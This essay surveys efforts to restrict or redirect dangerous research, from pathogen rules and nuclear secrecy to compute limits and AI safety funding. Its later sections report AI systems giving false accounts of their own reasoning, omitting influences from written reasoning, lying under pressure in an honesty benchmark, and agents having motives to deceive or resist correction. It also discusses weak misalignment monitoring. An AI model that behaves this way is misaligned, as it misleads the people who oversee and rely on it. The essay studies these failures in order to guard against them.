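President Trump ordered a wider halt in 2025, and the White House issued a lasting policy in July 2026. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, calling the policy the government's first "explicit prohibition" of this kind of dangerous research. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the government now refuses to fund seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune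 system, and the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus. The policy appears to cover all pathogens, where earlier rules concentrated on those that might cause a pandemic. An independent committee, rather than the funding agency, reviews doubtful projects. Offenders can lose their federal funding and be barred from new federal grants in the life sciences for five years. Extending the limits to privately funded research would require an act of Congress.

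The main argument is now about the downsides of restrictions. NIH and other agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, and 虎嗅网 reports that they remain paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) describes similar worries about vague wording among other supporters of tighter rules. Experts quoted by Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, fear that the limits will leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. These critics mostly accept that the government can stop research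 it funds, but they doubt that it can define the dangerous part precisely enough to spare the rest.

### Edited embryos and mirror bacteria

Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants will inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use it before people had settled questions of safety and reached broad agreement. In the same month the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications, and many other countries prohibit the practice by law. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited, and a third child with an edited genome was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made the practice a specific crime in 2021. Nobody else reported such a birth in the seven years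 after his announcement.

Whether this counts as success depends on how much harm a single breach can do. One breach seriously wronged three children and their families, but most would-be users still held back. A norm covering a pandemic virus would be worthless if it failed once in the same way. Demand for embryo editing has also been weak, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. But in 2025 several US start-ups began work on embryo editing, so the restriction may soon face a harder test.

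The newest case concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. The molecules of living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, and all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks, while mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror-image cells, warned in the journal Science that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked scientists not to create them and funders not to pay for the attempt. The US policy of July 2026 denies federal money to such work, although 虎嗅网 notes that no government has yet passed a law against it and that scientists disagree about a ban. Restraint requires little sacrifice because nobody yet knows how to build such a cell and no company sells anything that depends on one, so the restriction has not faced a real test.

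### Two restrictions with measured effects

None of these histories shows what would have happened without the restriction. Two groups of researchers tried to estimate this for other US rules by comparing the restricted field with a similar unrestricted one.

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed, though scientists could still use other money to work on new ones. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted how often later papers cited 16 important stem-cell papers from before the decision, as a measure of the research that built on them. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Both fields began with American breakthroughs in 1998 and seemed equally exciting, but their methods differed so much that researchers seldom moved between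 them. If American stem-cell research fell behind foreign work by more than American RNA interference research did, the policy was a likely cause.

American follow-on stem cell research was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007, though by 2007 the difference was too small to detect. The top 25 universities lost 33% on average and recovered almost completely, while other American institutions lost 46% and recovered only in part. Harvard's stem cell institute had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. For the most part, only scientists with rich donors or partners abroad could get around the limit.

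The drop began in 2001, before the policy could have affected many papers, so some of the early decline may reflect uncertainty about what the new president would do. Furman and colleagues also used other kinds of stem-cell research as the comparison group and found a decline only in 2002 and 2003. They trust that result less, because scientists who gave up on embryonic cells could easily switch to adult or animal ones. All of their estimates compare America with other countries, so they don't measure how much research the world lost.

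The other study, by Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, looked at dangerous pathogens. A 1996 law had created a list of regulated agents. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress restricted access to these agents and strengthened oversight of them, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts. Dias and her colleagues compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after 2002 with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the new rules did not cover.

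| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* | No change | No change |

These figures come from Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, who adds that the total number of papers rose because the government was spending far more on biodefence. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that American scientists did not leave the field in large numbers, as some had predicted they would, and that no small group of institutions came to control it. Turnover among authors rose, which did not happen in the *Klebsiella* field. Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, reports that the money went to paperwork, guards, cameras and walls. In 1998 Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, got clearance for a top-security laboratory in about a month. By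 2010 newcomers waited six to nine months before they could start training for one.

The spending boom itself may have caused part of the rise in cost. A field that grows this fast has to build laboratories and train newcomers before it publishes much. *Klebsiella* research had no such boom, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the rules from those of rapid growth. Neither group of researchers tried to measure safety. Their studies give good evidence of what restrictions cost, but nobody knows how many accidents or attacks the pathogen laws prevented.

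### Why some restrictions held

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of lasting control, which depended more on materials than on secrecy. Around 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard began to withhold papers that might help Germany build a bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes one withheld paper, which reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured this wrongly, so they rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. Withholding that one result may have delayed them by years. But the basic science of fission was already public, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Enriched uranium and plutonium remained hard to get. Vermeer notes that President Kennedy feared as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa,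 gave them up.

The restrictions that held applied to research that few people could do, that required scarce materials or equipment, and that offered little profit. Scientists also mostly agreed with these restrictions.

| Restriction | Few actors | Physical bottleneck | Weak commercial demand | Scientists agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Yes | Partly | Yes, at that stage | Mostly | Held in the West for seven months |
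| Cryptography | Not after 1976 | No | No | No | Failed |
| Stem-cell funding limits | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Slowed US work for several years |
| Gain-of-function funding limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Divided | Held for federally funded work |
| Heritable genome editing | Partly | Partly | Yes, until recently | Mostly | One known breach |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Spread slowly |

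The table covers a handful of cases, and several entries are debatable. It probably also makes restraint look rarer than it is, because people remember the weapons that countries built better than those they gave up. For example, most of the thirty-odd states that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme abandoned it.

AI only partly meets these conditions. There are still few actors at the frontier, but many more capable groups behind it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) observes that relatively few researchers can advance general AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. He adds that this obstacle to secrecy disappears once AI systems can do the research themselves. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drawn up a plan for halting dangerous AI development.

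The physical bottleneck is the supply of chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are a poor substitute for uranium as a point of control, because smugglers can move them, rivals can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Barnett accepts most of this but still thinks chips are the best available means of controlling AI.

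Commercial demand for AI is very strong, which makes restrictions on research harder to enforce as well as politically harder to adopt. The US restricted stem cell and gain-of-function research through grants, but companies pay for frontier AI research themselves, so a government can't stop it by refusing to fund it.

Shared norms are weak too. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed AI researchers between 2019 and 2021 about attempts to change how the field shares its work, and found that these attempts progressed slowly against a strong expectation that researchers publish their code and models. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, and during that time an undergraduate tried to reproduce it. Leading companies have since become more secretive, mainly to protect their lead. Yet some still publish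 research on how to spread training across many sites, which Barnett considers one of the main threats to any future limit.

### Restricting AI research by law

In the United States, the Constitution makes it harder to ban publishing a method than to ban using it. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a scheme for classifying AI research as a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction that stops speech before it is heard. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Cryptographers' successful challenge to export controls supports this reading. In 1996 a district court sided with Daniel Bernstein, who needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so whether software counts as speech is still unsettled.

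The Atomic Energy Act is the best precedent for keeping research secret. It treats information on the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 a judge relied on it to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information. A dangerous AI paper is harder to recognise than a weapon design, because most AI research is dual use.

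Lawmakers have more freedom to regulate what companies build than what they publish. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights, and that it does not cover hardware. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore be easier to defend in court than a ban on papers about training.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The main objection about the bill's drawbacks, as the headline indicates, is that if the precursor traits describe systems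 people already use, the ban would take away existing benefits along with future dangers. This resembles the complaint about tuberculosis research under the new pathogen policy.

In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. It would leave most present uses of AI alone, so it would sacrifice much less, but it would be harder to enforce. AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, and lawmakers would have to define when an AI tool stops assisting programmers and starts doing research itself. Outsiders also see little of this work because it happens inside the companies. A workable ban would need inspectors, or at least reports on how much of a company's research AI does.

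### Chips and the closing window

Barnett asks whether governments could restrict AI development later, even if they don't want to today. The plan he examines would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. Governments would move large clusters of AI chips into data centres they can monitor, track new chips from the factory, and admit inspectors from other countries. People could keep using existing models, which would preserve most of AI's present benefits.

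A limit on compute would weaken over time unless governments also restricted some research. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, it would take about 370 in three years at the slow rate, or about three in two years at the fast rate. No inspector could find a cluster that small. Barnett concludes that a limit on compute alone would delay AI by a few months at most.

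Training an AI model is almost impossible to undo. A few chips are enough to run the finished model, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, small enough for an ordinary portable drive. Governments that want to prevent the spread of a dangerous model therefore have to act before a company trains it. They will have no clear signal that it will soon be too late, so Barnett recommends inexpensive preparations now, such as requiring new chips to report their location and steering small customers towards renting compute instead of buying chips.

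These measures would be much less burdensome than a ban, and they would help with milder forms of regulation too. But they give governments more power over computing, the danger that Sastry and colleagues warned about. AI Frontiers starts from many of the same facts and reaches the opposite conclusion, that governments should adapt the bodies that already regulate medicine, aviation and banking because nobody can contain AI. This argument, like Ng's case for regulating uses, is convincing for ordinary products but not for a model that could do irreversible harm.

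Export controls are the only large-scale test so far of controlling AI through chips. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with weaker versions that stayed within the limits, and a year later the government extended the rules to cover them. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of one weakened chip, then allowed them again that summer. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip, to approved Chinese buyers in return for a share of the revenue.

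Smuggling has also weakened the controls. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He maintains that Nvidia itself complied with the rules.

By December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* US export controls have failed if they were meant to keep China from building advanced AI. The gap alone doesn't show whether they slowed China down, because nobody can observe how far it would have got with unlimited chips. Developers can also learn from the output of stronger models, which narrows the gap without new hardware. The record supports AI Frontiers' view that export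 controls delay China, though probably not by much. Washington also shortened that delay when it decided to allow sales of better chips, which was a political choice rather than a failure of enforcement.

### Withholding results

Governments and companies can also allow research but keep a dangerous result secret until others have prepared for it, as happened in cryptography in late 2026. In December, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, in The Record, described unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. US officials urged organisations to switch to newer systems faster, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials said the discoveries were separate from four papers that Anthropic had published on November 30 about lattice cryptography, a newer kind meant to resist quantum computers. An AI model had found the results in those papers, including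 a new attack, and a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack does not break the current US standards.

The reason for secrecy is stronger here than in the 1970s, when the NSA tried to keep a protective technology from the public. The officials of 2026 are withholding details of a weakness while people repair it, as software companies routinely do when someone reports a flaw. This works best when a repair exists and the secret only has to last until users have installed it. The H5N1 papers lacked that advantage because there was no vaccination campaign under way that a few months' delay would have given time to finish.

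A newly discovered weakness in encryption may not stay secret for long. GCHQ's lead in public-key encryption lasted only a few years, even though only a handful of mathematicians were working on the problem. If widely available AI models become able to find the same weaknesses, other people may need only months. Announcing that a weakness has been found would also help others work out where to look, but without an announcement few organisations would hurry to replace their encryption.

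### Whether governments would agree

A worldwide halt to AI research looks impractical at present because governments couldn't verify it, it would cost a great deal, and no major power is offering to join. But inspectors could probably enforce a limit on the largest training runs while chips remain concentrated, and the public would keep the models it already uses. The main obstacle to such a limit is political, since a country that accepted it alone would fear falling behind. A company or an intelligence agency can also hold back a single dangerous result without asking anyone.

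On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The proposal does not limit any particular research, and principles this broad are easy to sign. The independent checks could be the start of a verification system if governments let inspectors see how companies train their models.

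Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept intrusive inspections today, but thinks they might if they came to see inspections as the only way to avoid a catastrophic race. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, but four decades later it let American inspectors into its missile bases.

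## Measured results of steering research

A government that can't stop a line of research may still be able to redirect it. It can pay for safer work, tax the alternative or set a standard that only new technology will meet. None of this requires inspectors in data centres. Differential technology development depends on scientists and companies responding to such incentives, and economists have measured how strongly they respond in medicine and car making. There is less evidence about AI, where researchers also need to show that the redirected work makes AI systems safer.

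### The price of changing a scientist's topic

Scientists will change topics for research funding, but only for large amounts. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how scientists respond to calls for proposals from NIH. The agency mostly lets scientists suggest their own projects, but it also sets aside $2–3 million at a time for narrow topics such as childhood brain tumours. Myers measured how close each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that rates two documents as similar when both make heavy use of the same rare terms. The data covered about 20 million scientist–call pairs, and the scientist applied in roughly one in 1,800 of them.

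The calls offered different sums and lay at different distances from each scientist's past work, so Myers could estimate how much extra money makes up for extra distance. One standard deviation of distance, a modest step, mattered as much as a fourfold change in expected funding. In an appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. For this scientist, one standard deviation is about the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next working on a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV.

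Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on neglected topics, and a pot of $2.5 million attracts enough applicants when the topic is close to their work. For a topic *d* standard deviations further away, the estimate implies a pot of

$2.5 million × 4^d

if the same ratio holds at every distance. Half a standard deviation takes $5 million and a full one takes $10 million. The funder can therefore afford 40 calls on familiar topics but only 10 on topics one standard deviation away. The extra money isn't wasted, because a bigger pot pays for more or larger projects, but it covers a quarter as many topics. The funder would do better to find people who already work nearby. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity to a call was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

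Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and on subjects closer to the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers estimates that a scientist would change subject by 30% only if they expected to receive about $4 million. The average NIH grant in the data paid about $2 million in total.

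These estimates of what it costs to redirect scientists may be somewhat too high. NIH staff told Myers that they use the calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. If they offer more money for topics that scientists dislike for other reasons, the estimates will understate how much funding affects scientists' choices. The targeted calls also seem to have attracted more productive scientists, and Myers thinks this benefit may outweigh the extra cost.

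AI researchers can probably change topics more easily than virologists. A biologist who changes topic may need instruments that cost over $100,000 each, while someone who studies language models can switch from making them faster to making them more honest with much the same chips and code. Students can switch even more easily because they have not yet specialised. But a public funder has less influence over AI, where companies pay for most of the frontier work. Even in stem cell research, where the government was a major funder, rich donors partly made up for the limits on federal grants.

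### Fuel taxes and cleaner cars

Companies respond to what they expect to sell. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) examined whether expensive fuel leads firms to invent cleaner cars. The study followed 3,412 firms from 1986 to 2005 and counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, which leaves out most of the trivial ones. It classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on combustion engines as dirty.

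Fuel prices vary by country, mostly because of taxes, but the firms sell all over the world. Aghion and colleagues therefore gave each firm its own fuel price, an average of national prices weighted by where the firm had patented before 1986. A firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany would get weights of two thirds for the United States and one third for Germany, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. Firms faced different prices in the same year, so worldwide trends could not explain the results.

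| If this is 10% higher | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | About 10% more | About 6% fewer |
| The firm's own stock of clean patents | About 3% more | No clear change |
| The firm's own stock of dirty patents | About 1% more | About 6% more |
| Public research spending on clean transport | No clear change | No clear change |

The elasticity of clean patents with respect to the fuel price was 0.97, meaning that a 1% higher fuel price went with 0.97% more clean patents. If this held for large changes too, the fuel price would have to roughly double to double the number of clean patents. The rows on past patents show that firms with a long record in combustion engines kept improving them, so each year of delay makes the later change harder, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts.

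Aghion and colleagues were surprised to find no effect from public research spending. This is a reason to doubt that grants alone can change an industry's direction, though it doesn't prove that subsidies fail.

Later evidence favours standards over prices. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2021), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, repeated the analysis for 2000 to 2016, when the EU and the United States had announced much stricter limits on fuel use and carbon dioxide. They measured a standard's strictness by how far the average car maker still had to improve to meet the latest announced target. Strict standards led to many more clean patents, especially for electric and hydrogen cars. Fuel taxes seemed to help too, but fuel prices without the tax did not. Aghion and colleagues had found no effect from emission rules, but their index covered older limits on pollutants such as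 nitrogen oxides, which a firm can meet without giving up the combustion engine.

Controls on deployment can also steer research, as carbon dioxide standards for finished cars did. Those standards worked because firms knew the targets years ahead and could not meet them cheaply with existing technology. AI has no agreed unit like grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. A regulator could set a limit on how often a model may fail a safety test, but companies might then train their models to pass that particular test.

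Rozendaal and Vollebergh also found no evidence that standards or taxes reduced research on combustion engines, even as clean research grew. Growth in clean research may be enough for cars, because an electric car replaces a petrol car. But more research on AI safety doesn't replace research that makes AI more powerful, so growth in safety research alone is weak evidence that the danger is shrinking.

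### How much AI research is about safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety published between 2017 and 2022, only about 2% of all articles on AI (*The state of global AI safety research*, 2024). The annual number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over the period, which shows that researchers can move into the subject quickly, but the rest of the field was growing too.

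The count ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and leaves out companies' unpublished work. It also depends on how safety is defined. A method that stops a self-driving car from misreading a road sign and one that stops a model from deceiving its developers may both count, though they address very different dangers. The figure is therefore good evidence that safety was a minor subject in published research, but it is a poor guide to how much effort leading companies put into safety today.

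If safety research responded to rewards as clean-car patents did to fuel prices, raising its share from 2% to 4% would require roughly doubling those rewards. Nobody has estimated the real elasticity for safety research. Inside companies, the most important reward may be compute, but companies can easily break a promise to provide it. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team researching how to control AI far more capable than people. The team broke up within a year, and Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share.

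### Impact statements at NeurIPS

The AI field has also tried to steer itself. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of its most prestigious conferences, began requiring every paper to include a "broader impact statement" on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. AI conferences are a natural place to apply pressure because researchers' careers depend on them. But their reviewers judge scientific merit, and, as Shevlane points out, nobody owns the ideas in a published paper, so its authors cannot control how others use them.

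Shevlane identifies an incentive for authors to avoid controversial topics in these statements. A detailed description of a serious misuse gives reviewers a reason to object, so authors run less risk by writing a few vague sentences about privacy. The conference also allowed authors to state that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society. Its main power was to accept or reject papers, which is a blunt way to respond to a thoughtful account of a danger. The organisers reported rejecting only four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds that year.

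The other difficulty Shevlane raises is the gap between research and applications. Suppose a paper describes a way to train any neural network 5% faster. Hospitals could use it to read scans and police states could use it to recognise faces, but the authors know no more about either use than their readers. They can list both in their statement, but doing so gives them no reason to change the algorithm. Authors who work on face recognition itself can say much more, but they are a small share of the conference's authors.

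*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) categorizes the contents of a sample of the statements. The statements covered subjects including bias, jobs, privacy and the environment, and varied widely in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. The study can't show whether writing them changed anyone's research, though it probably seldom did, since authors wrote them after finishing the work. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, which includes a question about whether authors have discussed negative effects.

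Asking researchers about risks before a project begins seems to work better than asking for a statement with the finished paper, because researchers can still change the project and funders can still withhold the money. In Stanford HAI's grant programme, researchers received no money until they had discussed their project's risks with a panel from several disciplines. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These are researchers' own opinions about a programme that was funding them, and nobody checked whether the projects turned out safer.

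### The 2019 designs in practice

At Stanford in 2019, Li asked for AI that explains itself and needs less data, and Harari asked for a personal AI that protects its owner. Seven years later, engineers have built something like each of these, but the effects are not quite what Li and Harari had in mind.

Researchers can now trace some of what happens inside a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) followed the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal components estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave a clear and plausible but incorrect explanation, describing the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. The tracing method gave satisfying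 insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take a person hours to analyse.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation Li wanted. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions and looking for cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence about what a model is doing, but if it doesn't mention a motive, that is only weak evidence that the motive played no part.

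Harari doubted that people could use a correct explanation, and experiments partly support him. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people make decisions with AI advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions were no better than with the advice alone. Explainable AI may make ordinary users easier to manipulate, contrary to what Li expected, because explanations can also persuade. Explainability research has been more useful to specialists who look for faults in a model.

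**Data.** Developers did the opposite of what Li proposed and trained on more data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024, fifty times as many. Once trained, though, such a model can learn a new task from very few examples. A hospital can therefore adapt one to its own X-rays with little data, as Li wanted, but only because someone else first collected a large part of the internet to train it.

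The supply of text now limits this approach. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that after 2028 the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have therefore turned to a method in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and the model learns from those that succeed. This uses compute in place of human examples. It works much less well in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

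This kind of low-data AI does little to protect privacy. Companies adopted it because they were running out of text to train models on, and they have at least as much reason as before to collect information about their customers.

**Personal assistants.** In *Worse Together* (November 2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings in which users drew on shared resources. The group did worse when each user had a personal agent than when one agent served everyone.

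A likely reason is an old problem in economics, the overuse of shared resources. If ten farmers share a well, each gains by taking a little more water, and an assistant loyal to one farmer will help that farmer take it. A single agent that answers to all ten can consider the effect on the well. The study shows that loyalty to the user, which Harari saw as the solution, can harm other people. But a shared agent has its own fault from his point of view, because whoever controls it has power over everyone it serves. The study doesn't test Harari's main hope, protection from manipulation, and its simulations may exaggerate how selfishly real users would instruct their agents.

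### Whether AI has become safer

Outside assessments of whether a leading company's models are safe, and why, are a direct test of this work. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published one in October 2026, its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or to training that makes models behave well.

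METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Based on examples omitted from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This review covers one company and concerns only catastrophic risk. Because of safety research, models may well refuse more harmful requests and make fewer offensive remarks than they did in 2020. But if catastrophic risk is low mainly because models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it will not stay low as they improve. A change in risk is also becoming harder to notice because, as Chan and colleagues observe, recent generations of AI systems are harder to oversee. Steering has produced more safety research, but by METR's account that research is not yet the main reason risk is low today.

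### Scientist AI

Most safety research tries to improve the kind of AI that companies already build. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build a different kind. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out the plan that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

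Companies now train AI agents to achieve goals, which gives an agent a reason to deceive people or resist correction if doing so would help achieve them. Scientist AI would have no goals in the world. One part would propose theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. The system would keep many theories, weigh each by how well it fits the evidence, and give its answers as probabilities. It would also treat human writing as evidence of what people say rather than as text to imitate, so it could learn that people make false claims without learning to make them.

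Besides helping scientists, such a system could act as a guard for ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block it if the figure was too high. In an invented case, the guard has three theories about what will happen if an agent deletes a set of files:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is right | Probability of harm if it is |
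|---|---|---|
| The files are old copies | 70% | 1% |
| Some staff still use them | 20% | 5% |
| A hospital system depends on them | 10% | 60% |

The overall probability of harm is 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 7.7%. A guard with a 5% limit would block the deletion, but an agent that acted only on the most likely theory, under which the probability of harm is 1%, would go ahead with it.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), from Bengio's group, gives some mathematical support for this. It proves limits on how far the true probability of harm can exceed a cautious estimate that gives extra weight to theories that are both plausible and alarming. The proofs assume that the guard's set of theories includes the correct one and that the guard can calculate how likely each theory is. Neither assumption is realistic for a system that has to reason about the whole world,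 so any practical version will rely on approximations that the proofs do not cover. The paper's experiments used a toy problem, and the 2025 plan describes a design rather than a trained system.

A system without goals could also acquire them from its users. If someone keeps asking it which action would best achieve some aim, and then carries out the answer, it becomes part of an agent. Bengio and his co-authors recognise this danger. Scientist AI would also do little about Harari's 2018 fear of an obedient machine in a dictator's hands, because dictators too would find an honest scientific adviser useful. Companies earn money from agents that act, so Scientist AI has a better commercial future as a guard on those agents than as a replacement for them. Its use as a guard would also fit the car makers' experience, since a company would buy one if a law required agents to pass such a check.

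### Research that serves both safety and capability

Critics of safety research object that much of it makes AI more powerful. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers interested in safety did much to develop it as a way to teach AI goals that nobody knows how to write down. In 2022 OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success, which intensified the race between companies.

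*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the results of safety tests follow language models' general capability. It summarised each model's capability in a single score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared that score with the model's safety results. Many safety tests followed capability closely, including a popular test of truthfulness. A company can get a better result on such a test just by training a bigger model, and present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Other tests did not follow capability, including some that measure bias or a tendency to flatter users. On tests of dangerous knowledge in biology and computer security, more capable models scored worse on safety.

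The study is a fair criticism of the tests but a weaker one of the research. A correlation across models doesn't show that work on truthfulness caused capabilities to improve, and a more capable model that gives fewer false answers is safer in some respects. The practical lesson was to build tests that separate honesty from capability, which Ren and another group of colleagues did in 2025 with *The MASK Benchmark*. They first established what a model believed, then pressured it to say something else, for instance by asking it to defend a company's reputation. A model counts as dishonest only if it contradicts its own belief, so knowing more facts doesn't raise its score. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest.

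Defenders of safety research reply that companies adopt methods because they are useful. Human feedback spread to every major company without a law because it made products better, while a safety technique that makes products worse needs a regulator to require it. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, also argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that companies would soon have found something similar anyway, and that solving the simple version let researchers move on to harder problems. He can't prove the first point, since nobody can observe what would have happened without his work. But human feedback was a fairly obvious idea with large commercial rewards, so a long delay seems unlikely.

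The reply is convincing about work that companies want, but that work needs outside money least. A public funder or charity achieves more by paying for safety work that doesn't improve sales, such as tests like MASK, independent evaluations, or a design like Bengio's that no large company is selling.

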